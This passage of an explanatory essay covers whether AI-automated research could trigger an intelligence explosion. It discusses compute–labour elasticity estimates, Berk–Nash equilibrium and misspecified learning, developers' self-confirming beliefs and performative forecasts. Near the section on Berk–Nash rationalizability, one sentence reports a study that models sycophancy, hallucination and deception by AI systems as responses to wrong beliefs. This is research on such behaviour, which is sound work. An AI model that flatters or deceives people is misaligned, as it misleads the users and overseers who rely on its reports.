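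Cotra's assumptions match the second row. With fixed compute, progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 2, nearly twice Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07. The comparison is rough because Tadepalli's model omits experiment compute. Anthropic's compute is also still growing, which helps sustain a fast pace. But the Cobb–Douglas assumption that makes AI's help look so large also makes an explosion harder to sustain, so a reader who accepts Cotra's factor of 10 should accept both consequences.

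### One dataset and two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, the two inputs are very good substitutes, and a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would go with a rise of about 380-fold in compute per employee.

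Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those models keep growing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

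The conclusion reverses because the two versions use different prices. In both, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling. Companies were therefore spending a growing share on something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that they were substituting it for labour. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. On that measure, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

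Two standard errors either side of the estimates give ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for experiments, using the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each. A forecaster who considered only one version would be confident that σ was above 1 if it was the raw-compute version, and below 1 if it was the experiments version. This is the false certainty we would expect from Berk's theorem when a learner rules out the alternatives, except that here we don't know which version is wrong, or whether both are.

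Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They have better data for the version with raw compute, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct. For the experiments version, they knew of only one ratio of research compute to training compute, one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

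Forecasts should not rely heavily on either estimate. Developers could address this directly by publishing how much compute they used for research each year, which would replace the weakest number in the dataset.

### What the 2026 papers add

Tadepalli studies a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. His σ, which he sets at 0.61, measures how well output on one research task can make up for too little on another. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research capacity beyond about 5.9 times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. Because the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, an explosion is possible even with σ below 1.

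Tadepalli estimates this second kind of return, on capability, at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns have to exceed 1, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. He derives the capability figure from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how common very long tasks are, so the doubts about the longest tasks in that series also apply to his estimate.

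In his model, 49% of simulations end in an explosion, but the model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute. Someone who gave even odds to each of Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity σ, and agreed with them that an explosion is implausible when σ is below 1, would cut the 49% to about 25%. This assumes the two kinds of bottleneck are independent, but it shows how much the result depends on σ, which nobody has measured well.

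Ord's argument that a round of improvement has a minimum length applies even if labour can replace compute perfectly and r is well above 1. Brinsa gives the example of an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up but still has to wait for a training run. If developers cannot shorten those runs, adding AI researchers can bring the next generation forward only so far. But Ord also notes that models built on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out the option of making the AI more intelligent, so they may understate how much the feedback loop can speed up progress.

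People who expect feedback assume that research labour can keep replacing experiment compute, and that AI's help will grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. People who expect bottlenecks assume that experiments, human-only tasks or waiting time will hold progress back. METR's finding of a doubling is compatible with either set of assumptions. A second doubling would be too, unless it came with a good measure of how much research labour and experiment compute went into it.

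A developer could produce better evidence by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of experiment compute but the same AI tools. This would separate the two inputs, as halving x while holding z fixed does in the invented example. Developers normally buy chips and hire researchers according to what they expect to work. A company that believes compute is the bottleneck will buy more compute, so its record will contain few observations that could show it was wrong.

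## What is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and when do beliefs reach one?

If a company buys more chips because it believes chips are the bottleneck, its records are *endogenous* data, meaning their distribution depends on the learner's own actions. Berk's theorem doesn't cover such data. Economists have worked out where the loop from beliefs to actions to data and back to beliefs can settle, and when it never does.

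### Two conditions that must hold together

In 2016 Esponda and Pouzo defined such a resting point and named it a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. For a single learner, it consists of a long-run pattern of actions, in which she takes action a in a share s(a) of periods, and a belief about the parameter θ. Together they must meet two conditions:

1. Optimal action: every action in the pattern gives her the highest expected payoff, according to her belief.
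2. Best-fit belief: she gives probability only to values of θ that minimise the sum of s(a) · K(θ, a) over all actions.

Here K(θ, a) is the KL divergence between the distribution of results that action a produces and the distribution that θ predicts. The sum weights each action by how often she takes it, so actions she never takes have no effect. A change in her behaviour can therefore change which parameter fits best, even if the world and her model class stay the same.

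We can't check either condition alone, because the best-fit belief depends on her actions and her optimal actions depend on her belief. So we start from some pattern of actions, find the beliefs that best fit the data it produces, and then find the actions that are optimal under those beliefs. If this leads back to the original pattern, the pattern is a *fixed point* of the procedure and therefore an equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo proved that at least one equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, although it may require the learner to mix several actions. Their main requirement is that her model class must not treat anything that can happen as impossible.

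The definition extends to several people, each with their own model, whose actions affect one another's results. *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, also requires everyone to act optimally given their beliefs, but it requires those beliefs to be correct.

### Wrong about what nobody tries

*Self-confirming equilibrium*, an older concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed in 1993, lies between the two. In it, people's beliefs match everything they observe but may be wrong about actions they never try.

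Suppose a commuter's usual road takes 30 minutes and a side road takes 20. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the side road takes 45 minutes and a 10% chance that it takes 20. She therefore expects it to take 42.5 minutes on average, so she never tries it, and driving her usual road gives her no evidence that could correct her belief.

Her model is correctly specified, since she considers the truth possible, and a single trip would reveal it. She expects that trip to take 12.5 minutes longer than her usual one on average, but it has a 10% chance of saving her 10 minutes on every later day. If she looked ahead and expected to commute for another month, she would try it.

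Esponda and Pouzo showed that a Berk–Nash equilibrium is always self-confirming if the learner's model class contains the truth. If the models that best fit the data also agree about the consequences of every action, including those she never takes, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When the class excludes the truth, she can try every action repeatedly and still hold a false belief, and which false belief she holds depends on how often she tries each action.

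A wrong model can still lead to the right action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker's tax rate rises with her income, but she thinks it is constant. Suppose the tax on income z is 0.1z², her income equals her effort x plus noise, and effort costs x²/2. With the correct model, she would choose an effort of 0.83. If she assumes that tax is a fixed fraction of income, she mistakes her average rate for the rate on the next dollar and chooses 0.91. But if she fits a straight line with an intercept, and the noise in her income is normal, the slope of her line equals the true rate on the next dollar, averaged over the noise, so she chooses 0.83.

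### Overconfidence that lowers effort

The next worker is wrong about her own ability. Her output is

(ability + effort) · θ + noise

where θ is the return to effort. Her ability is 1 and θ is 1, but she is certain that her ability is 2. She doesn't know θ and learns it from her output. An effort of a costs her a²/2.

According to her model, her expected payoff is (2 + a)·θ − a²/2, which is highest when a = θ. Her best effort doesn't depend on her ability, so overconfidence alone does no harm. If she starts out believing that θ is 1, she chooses an effort of 1, which is right.

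She then expects an average output of 3 and gets 2. Since she is sure of her ability, she attributes the shortfall to θ and lowers her estimate of it to 2/3. The table assumes that she keeps each level of effort long enough to average out the noise and then estimates θ from that stage alone.

| Effort | Average output she expects | Average output she gets | New estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
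| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 |
| 0.618 (limit) | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |

She works less after each estimate, and the lower output then reduces her next estimate. The process stops when her effort a equals the best-fit θ, so a = (1 + a)/(2 + a). This simplifies to a² + a = 1, whose positive solution is about 0.618. Her payoff has fallen from 1.5 to about 1.43.

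At this point her model predicts her average output perfectly, so nothing she sees gives her a reason to doubt it. Her case differs from the commuter's if she tries something new. At an effort of 2, she would expect an output of 2.47 but get 3. She would then raise her estimate of θ, but no finite level of effort would lead her to the true value of 1 while she remained certain that her ability was 2.

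The example is a special case of the model in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018). They call such learning self-defeating because the freedom to act on what she learns makes her beliefs less accurate. If she had had to keep her effort at 1, her estimate would have stopped at 0.667, closer to the truth.

The damage can be much larger than the original error. In another of their examples, a policymaker tries to match a policy to an unknown condition. The outcome is his ability plus the condition, minus a loss that grows with the mismatch. Suppose his ability and the condition are both 0, he is certain that his ability is 1, and each unit of mismatch lowers the outcome by 0.5. If he has to keep the policy at the correct value of 0, he comes to believe that the condition is −0.67. If he can adjust the policy to his beliefs, his belief and the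 policy both settle at −2, and he loses 1 unit in every period.

If each unit of mismatch instead lowers the outcome by 0.9, he ends up at −10 and loses 9 units per period. This larger effect moves him further from the truth because his mistakes create a bigger shortfall, which he has to blame on the condition.

Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. If the policymaker believes his ability is −1, good results lead him to think too well of the condition, but the losses from his badly matched policy then lower his estimate again. He never loses more than half a unit per period in this example. Heidhues and colleagues proved that in this model the loss from underconfidence can't exceed the size of the original error, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of it.

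An overconfident person's learning isn't always self-defeating. Suppose a team's output depends only on the leader's effort and the team's total ability. A leader who overrates himself will underrate his colleagues by the same amount, so he gets the total right and chooses the best effort. Learning is self-defeating when the best action depends much more on the unknown condition than on the learner's own ability, or when the two affect it in opposite directions. A manager deciding how much to delegate is in the second situation, because he should delegate more if his colleagues are more able and less if he is more able himself.

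*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports experimental support for the theory. Biased participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and in some cases letting them experiment and gather new information was counterproductive.

### If behaviour settles

The main theorem about learning is that if the learner's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo give a short proof for one learner. Suppose she eventually takes the same action nearly all the time. Her data become more and more like repeated draws from one distribution, so by an extension of Berk's theorem, her beliefs concentrate on the parameter values that best fit those data. Her action is optimal under her beliefs at every date, and small changes in belief can't make a clearly inferior action optimal. So the action she settles on must be optimal under some belief over the best-fit parameters,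 which is the definition of an equilibrium.

The theorem identifies actions that can't last, but it doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle or that a learner will reach any particular equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo needed extra assumptions to prove a converse: the best-fitting models must make the same predictions about the actions people actually take, and people must be able to make mistakes that shrink over time. Under these assumptions, a group convinced early on that an equilibrium action is right can keep taking it until the evidence supports doing so.

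### The monopolist who never settles

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a learner with a wrong model can keep changing her mind forever. In Esponda and Pouzo's version of his example, a monopolist with no costs charges either 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so her average revenue is 68 or 20. She doesn't know this. She believes that

sales = α − β · price + noise

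with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has α = 42 and β = 4, both outside her ranges.

If she always charges 2, her best fit is α = 40 and β = 3, which gives exactly the 34 units she sells. But it also predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so she eventually raises the price. If she always charges 10, several lines fit her average sales of 2 equally well, and all of them predict a revenue of between 53 and 60 at the low price, so she eventually cuts the price. Neither price alone is therefore an equilibrium, and by the theorem her price can't converge.

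The only equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 10 in 1/36 of periods. The best-fit line then has α = 40 and β = 10/3 and predicts revenue of 66.67 at either price, so she is indifferent between them. She charges 2 for a long run of periods, comes to think that 10 would pay better, tries it, sells almost nothing and goes back to 2, rather than choosing at random each period.

Unlike the overconfident worker, she is wrong about results she sees repeatedly. At the low price she expects to sell 33.3 units and sells 34 on average, and at the high price she expects 6.7 and sells 2. The two errors balance so that her average revenue is the 66.67 she expects. If she checked only her total revenue, she would find nothing wrong, but if she compared sales with forecasts at each price, she could see that her line doesn't fit. But as a committed learner, she has no other line to switch to.

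The cycling costs her only about 2% of the revenue she could earn by always charging 2. Nyarko also showed that the price would converge to the optimal one if the seller's model were correctly specified.

### Actions that cycle and averages that converge

Although the monopolist's price never settles, we can still predict how often she charges each price. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, developed a method for this. They showed that once the data are plentiful, a learner's beliefs depend almost entirely on how often she has taken each action. Those shares therefore determine her next action, which in turn changes the shares slightly. If s is the share of the first t periods in which she charged 10, the next share is

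s + (1 − s)/(t + 1) if she charges 10, and s − s/(t + 1) if she charges 2.

She prefers to charge 10 when s is below 1/36 and 2 when it is above. The share therefore moves towards 1/36 from either side. Esponda and colleagues proved that in examples like this it converges with probability one.

It may take a long time, because each new period changes the average less than the one before. Suppose she charged 10 in 50 of her first 100 periods. If we ignore noise, she then charges only 2 until period 1,800, when those 50 high-priced periods have fallen to 1/36 of the record. For most of that time, she would seem to have settled on the low price permanently.

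Sometimes even the share of choices that go to each action doesn't converge. Suppose the learner whose beliefs about a fair coin kept swinging between 0.25 and 0.75 can pay 0.6 before each flip to bet on heads or tails, and she receives 1 if she is right. When heads are ahead, she is at least 75% sure that the chance of heads is 0.75, so she bets on heads. When tails are ahead, she bets on tails. She loses 0.1 per bet on average. Since one side can stay ahead for longer than all the earlier flips combined, the share of her bets on heads never settles either.

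Esponda and Pouzo report a 2017 finding by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack that people who care about the future may keep seeing a benefit in experimenting. Their actions can then fail to converge where the actions of people who think only about the current period would settle.

### Which equilibria attract beliefs

Always betting on heads is a Berk–Nash equilibrium for the learner with two values. The values 0.25 and 0.75 fit equally well, so under the definition she can be certain of 0.75, which makes heads the best bet. Always betting on tails is also an equilibrium. Never betting is one too if she gives each value a probability of one half, but she never settles on any of the three.

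Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack explained why in 2021. If two values of the parameter fit equally well, random runs in the data will sooner or later convince the learner of each, so she will keep taking an action only if it is optimal under both. They proved that behaviour can converge only to equilibria with this property, which they call *uniform*. None of the bettor's three equilibria is uniform, so her actions can't converge, and we can show this without studying the random walk.

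They also found that, with finite sets of actions and outcomes, learners who start with nearby beliefs reach an equilibrium with high probability exactly when it is *uniformly strict*, meaning that its action is the only optimal one under every belief about the best-fit parameters. This holds even for learners who plan ahead. Esponda and Pouzo explain that the equilibrium action stays clearly best as long as beliefs are close to the best fit, and taking it produces data that tend to keep them there.

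Suppose a manager decides before each job whether to supervise her staff. Left alone, they succeed at 80% of jobs, but under supervision they succeed at only 40%. The manager believes that their success rate is either 80% or 40%, and that supervision has no effect on it. A failed job costs 10 without supervision and 5 with it, and supervision costs 2. According to her model, she should supervise whenever she thinks 40% is the more likely success rate.

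If she leaves her staff alone, they succeed 80% of the time and she sees no need to supervise them. Their success rate is 40% when she supervises them, so she thinks the supervision was justified. Both policies are uniformly strict equilibria, and under each one her beliefs predict her results perfectly, but the average cost per job is 2 without supervision and 5 with it.

We can bound the chance that she ever abandons the better policy. While she leaves her staff alone, each success halves her odds on the 40% rate and each failure triples them. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, so these odds form a martingale. A positive martingale reaches nine times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/9. If she starts out 90% sure that her staff succeed 80% of the time, the chance that bad luck ever makes her start to supervise is at most 11%. If she starts out 99% sure,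 it is at most about 1%. The same bounds apply to the chance that she ever stops supervising if she starts out equally sure that her staff need supervision.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved that when learners think their actions don't affect outcomes, and their prior rules out no value in their class, they reach each uniformly strict equilibrium with positive probability. Two managers with the same prior, the same model and equally able staff can therefore end up with opposite policies because of luck in the first few jobs, and each would have years of data that appeared to support her policy.

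### When a tiny error decides everything

In a 2023 paper, Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii studied the convergence of beliefs rather than actions. They showed that we can prove which beliefs are stable in a much wider range of problems by using an odds ratio like the manager's, raised to a suitable power. The method works even when the equilibrium definition does not distinguish between two beliefs.

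In an example from their work, a learner wants to find out whether her ability is low or high. She chooses how much effort to make and sees whether she succeeds. She makes at least some effort while she is unsure, but less and less as she becomes more certain. Suppose her ability is low and her true chance of success is 0.31 + 0.2 × effort. She thinks the chance is 0.30 + 0.2 × effort if her ability is low and 0.30 + 0.4 × effort if it is high, so her only mistake is to think that her chance of success with no effort is 0.30 instead of 0.31.

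At an effort of 0.5, she succeeds 41% of the time. This is much closer to the 40% that low ability predicts than to the 50% that high ability predicts, so the data favour the truth, which is that her ability is low. But as she becomes surer of this, she reduces her effort. At an effort of 0.04, she succeeds 31.8% of the time, while low ability predicts 30.8% and high ability 31.6%. High ability now fits better, because she mistakes the extra successes from the base rate for a sign of talent. Her belief that her ability is low therefore weakens whenever she gets close to certainty. When she is nearly certain that her ability is high, her effort is just as small and the data again favour high ability, so that belief can last.

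At zero effort both explanations fit equally well, so certainty of either is a Berk–Nash equilibrium belief, but only certainty of the false one is stable. Frick, Iijima and Ishii proved that with several possible levels of ability, beliefs converge to the highest level whatever the true level is. A smaller error in the base rate doesn't prevent this, though her effort has to fall further before the false explanation fits better. A model that is nearly right can therefore lead to beliefs that are far from right.

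### Ruling out what cannot last

Another approach identifies the actions that a learner must eventually abandon, without following her whole path. For the overconfident worker, the θ that best fits the results of any single level of effort a is (1 + a)/(2 + a), which is at least 0.5 and always below 1. Her estimate from all her data is a weighted average of such values, so in the long run both it and her effort lie between 0.5 and 1. Effort in that range implies a θ between 0.6 and 0.667. Effort in that narrower range implies a θ between 0.615 and 0.625, and the range keeps narrowing until only 0.618 is left.

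Heidhues and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that beliefs converge with probability one in their model, under some regularity conditions. In 2025 Esponda and Pouzo turned it into a general method, *Berk–Nash rationalizability*. The method starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes any that could not be justified by a belief that best fits the outcomes of the remaining actions. They report that, with probability one, every action a learner keeps returning to survives this process. If only one action survives, the learner must converge to it. The monopolist's two prices both survive, because the best-fit belief from each price justifies the other. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to model sycophancy, hallucination and deception by AI systems as optimal responses to wrong beliefs.

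### Decisions that change the situation

Everyone so far has faced the same decision repeatedly. Often, though, an action changes the situation for the next decision, as when someone spends money she could have invested. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extended the definition to such problems. An equilibrium is then a long-run pattern of situations and actions that must reproduce itself from one period to the next.

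The theorem about learning needs more assumptions here. A steady state is an equilibrium if, for example, every situation keeps recurring, or if all the best-fitting models make the same predictions for every action. Without such conditions, a fixed belief may not be enough to describe even a steady state, because the learner has to account for how her beliefs will change. As before, she is not guaranteed to reach a steady state.

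A quantity that keeps growing never returns to an earlier level, so it can't be part of a pattern that reproduces itself. So to apply the theory to AI research, we need to describe the research using quantities that can stabilize, such as the growth rate of software efficiency or the share of a developer's budget spent on chips.

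## Can an AI developer's beliefs produce the evidence that confirms them?

Unlike outside forecasters, developers create much of the data on whether automating research works. The following model and its numbers are invented to show how a developer's low opinion of automation could lead it to produce evidence that sustains that opinion.

Let a be the share of effort, from 0 to 1, that a developer puts into automating its research. This costs a²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The true extra progress per period is 0.2a when a is at most 0.3, and 0.2a + (a − 0.3) when a is higher. Automation does little at first, perhaps because AI systems that handle only parts of a project still have to wait for people to do the rest. Above the threshold, each extra unit of effort adds 1.2 instead of 0.2. The developer's managers are instead certain that extra progress is θa plus noise,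 and they estimate θ from their results.

In the developer's model, choosing a share a gives a payoff of θa − a²/2, which is highest at a = θ. If the developer keeps to one share for a long time, the best-fit θ is the actual extra progress divided by a. This equals 0.2 for any share up to 0.3, and 1.2 − 0.3/a for larger shares. In equilibrium, a must equal the best-fit θ it produces. Up to 0.3, only a = 0.2 meets this condition. Above 0.3, the condition is a = 1.2 − 0.3/a, or a² − 1.2a + 0.3 = 0, which has solutions at about 0.355 and 0.845.

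| Share a | Progress the managers expect | Actual progress | Payoff | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Stable equilibrium |
| 0.355 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.063 | Unstable equilibrium |
| 0.845 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.357 | Stable equilibrium |
| 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | True optimum |

The true optimum is 1 because every unit above the threshold adds 1.2 and costs at most 1. The managers never reach it, even from the upper equilibrium, because they mistake the average return of 0.845 for the return on the next unit.

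Developers' final beliefs depend on their starting beliefs. Suppose they keep each share fixed long enough to average out the noise, then estimate θ from that stage alone. A starting belief of 0.34 falls to 0.32, 0.26 and then 0.2. A starting belief of 0.37 rises to 0.39, 0.43 and 0.50, and eventually settles at 0.845. Two developers who initially have almost the same opinion of automation could therefore end up with payoffs of 0.02 and 0.357.

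At a share of 0.2, the wrong model fits everything the managers observe. Small experiments don't reveal the error, because the model is also exactly right at 0.1 and 0.3. The managers would have to try a share above 0.3 to find it. At a share of 1, for example, they would expect extra progress of 0.2 and get 0.9.

A single trial at full effort might not be enough, though. If the developer fits θ to its whole record and we ignore noise, one period at full effort after 50 periods at an effort of 0.2 raises its estimate to 0.43, which is high enough to keep climbing. After 200 periods at 0.2, the same trial raises the estimate only to 0.28, and the estimate then falls back. The result would be far above the developer's forecast, but a committed learner can only average it with earlier results.

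The managers wouldn't run the trial even if they looked further ahead. The commuter who never tried the side road thought it might be quicker, so she would have tested it if she were patient. The managers no longer have any such doubt. Esponda and Pouzo show that at a steady state of this kind, a learner sees no value in learning because she expects her beliefs to stay the same whatever happens. The managers expect that they would lose 0.32 from a period at full effort and learn nothing.

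Real research may not have such a threshold. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. The first run picks the easy apples, so running the same robot again gains little. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work, but a second run did not add another week's worth. METR also found that agents outperform people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. A developer that tried automation only on a small scale would then overestimate it, the opposite of the managers' mistake.

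But agents can do more with each new model, and METR expects that the returns on agents will eventually fall no faster than the returns on people. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level. Someone who measured low returns in early 2026 could have been right then but wrong later, and they would see no evidence of the change unless they kept testing.

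### Why pessimism lasts longer

Without the threshold, extra progress is 0.2a at every share, and the managers' model includes the true relationship. If they begin as optimists who believe that θ is 0.845, they invest 0.845, expect extra progress of 0.714 and get 0.169. Their estimate and their investment then both fall to 0.2, the correct value. They lose 0.21 per period while the mistake lasts, whereas the pessimists in the world with the threshold lose 0.38 per period forever.

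The optimists also learn faster because they invest more. If results have a standard deviation of 0.1, investing a share of 0.845 for one period gives them an estimate of θ with a standard error of 0.12. Their error of 0.645 is more than five times as large, so they are very unlikely to miss it. Pessimists who believe that θ is 0.05 invest a share of only 0.05, which gives them a standard error of 2 after one period. They would need to invest at that share for about 180 periods before the standard error fell to 0.15, the size of their own error.

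Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it avoid it and don't. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a bad impression makes people sample an option less rather than avoid it entirely. In one of his examples, a learner sees two results from an option whose true average is zero. If their average is positive, she samples ten more, and otherwise one more. Her final average is below zero 59% of the time. On average, ten more results bring a first average of 1 down to 1/6, but one more result brings a first average of −1 up only to −2/3.

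Denrell's bias fades as samples accumulate. Bayesians who allow for sample size are unbiased on average, although more than half still end up with estimates below that average. The managers' error at 0.2 persists because their model rules out the threshold and they never collect data beyond it.

Overconfidence in one's own ability can correct itself for a similar reason. *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) describes a model in which people who overrate themselves blame their surroundings for poor results and move on. After failing in many places, they can no longer blame their surroundings. People who underrate themselves credit their surroundings for their unexpected success, so they may stay somewhere mediocre forever. Heidhues and colleagues found instead that overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence, but the people in their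 model could neither leave nor revise their opinion of their own ability. An optimistic developer is therefore more likely to discover its mistake if it tries several ways of automating research than if it keeps adjusting one.

### How an optimist can avoid correction

Optimistic managers can keep overestimating automation if something else is also speeding up progress and they credit automation with it. Suppose extra progress is 0.2a + 0.48, where 0.48 comes from new chips, but the managers attribute all of it to automation. The best-fit θ is then 0.2 + 0.48/a, which equals a when a is 0.8. At that share, they expect extra progress of 0.64 and get 0.64. They should invest 0.2, and they lose 0.18 per period by investing 0.8 instead.

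The managers would discover their error if they cut their investment to 0.2, because they would expect extra progress of 0.16 and get 0.52. Now suppose that chips and automation grow together, so that the chips add 0.6a instead of a fixed 0.48. The managers' estimate of 0.8 then fits at every share, so they are in the same position as the two camps whose inputs always rose together. Their budget may be sensible if they have to buy both, but they would be wrong about what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, which is what forecasts of a software explosion depend on.

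OpenAI's own figures carry this risk. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that this number rose along with use of the company's coding agents. The company's available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. OpenAI doesn't claim to have separated the effects of the two, and it warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. A reader who already believed in strong feedback could easily overlook that warning.

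### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The managers affect the data through their investments, but a forecast can also affect the data directly if other people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey of the field also titled *Performative Prediction*, give two examples. If a video site displays a video prominently because it predicts that someone will like it, that person becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it.

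The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that there is always some forecast that would come true if published, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose both forecast and outcome lie between 0 and 1. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so without jumps the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

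Suppose, as an invented example, that AI progress would be 2 doublings a year if everyone forecast 2. In one world, faster forecasts attract more money, and the actual pace is 1 + 0.5p when the forecast is p. A forecast of 4 then raises the pace to 3, so it partly fulfils itself. In another world, faster forecasts lead to delays, and the pace is 3 − 0.5p. There, a forecast of 4 lowers the pace to 1 and turns out badly wrong. A forecast of 2 comes true in both worlds, so people who see it succeed still can't tell which world they are in.

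If forecasters use the latest outcome as their next forecast, both worlds converge on 2. The first goes from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and the second from 4 to 1, 2.5 and 1.75. But if delays were so strong that the pace was 6 − 2p, a forecast of 2.1 would lead to 1.8, then 2.4, 1.2 and 3.6, moving further from 2 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the error measure, a model repeatedly retrained on new data converges if the data respond weakly enough to it.

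A model at such a resting point is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these points to echo chambers, because no other model fits the data collected there better, even if another would do better once in use. Performative stability is the condition that a Berk–Nash equilibrium places on beliefs when the learner always takes the same action, if log-likelihood is the measure of error and the model affects the data only through the action that is best according to it.

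Accuracy alone is therefore a poor goal. The managers at 0.2 forecast their progress perfectly but earn a twentieth of what they could. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always achievable, no matter how predictions affect the data, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits a model to the world as it is, from *steering*, which moves the world towards the model. A developer that forecasts its own progress can do both. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and reported that month that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second success would be stronger evidence of what the company can do when it tries than of its staff's ability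 to predict AI progress in general.

### Where developers' beliefs reach the data

Developers have a lot of freedom in how they use their computing power. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used figures that became available when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. They found that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and models that nobody releases. Researchers have to choose among many possible experiments, so they may never test an idea they consider hopeless and may never get a result from it.

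A judgement can redirect this compute quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Competition has had a similar effect. Citing ten current and former employees, Criddle (2026) reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that the company had moved resources from experimental work to its main language models.

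Beliefs clearly affect which experiments a developer runs, but the beliefs in these two cases were about security and competition. It is still conjecture that a developer has missed high returns to automation because it expected low ones, and OpenAI, at least, is investing heavily. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was spending over $600 a day on agents at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day.

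Beliefs can also affect test results, because researchers decide which tasks to give to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones. A cautious company that delegates only routine tasks records 80% success. A bold company that delegates equal numbers of both records only 60%, but it also learns how agents perform on hard tasks. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks by how long a person would need, and it found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Researchers may still pick the easier tasks within each group, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome it can't establish.

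The choice of test matters just as much. In Udinmwen's account of OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. A company that tracked only training runs would think automation was much further along than one that tracked only inference code. OpenAI published both results, which counts against the idea that it chose its tests to suit its expectations. Nobody has shown that any developer has chosen tests for that reason.

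Forecasts may also bring in money. Harrison, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI*, a profile from the investment firm Contrary, describe a loop in which technical advances attract investment that pays for more advances. Developers do use their research figures this way. In a September essay about its business, for example, OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent workdays to show how much work AI makes worth doing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic warned of self-improving AI within two years days after it had reportedly filed to go public, although the document containing the warning also called for a slowdown.

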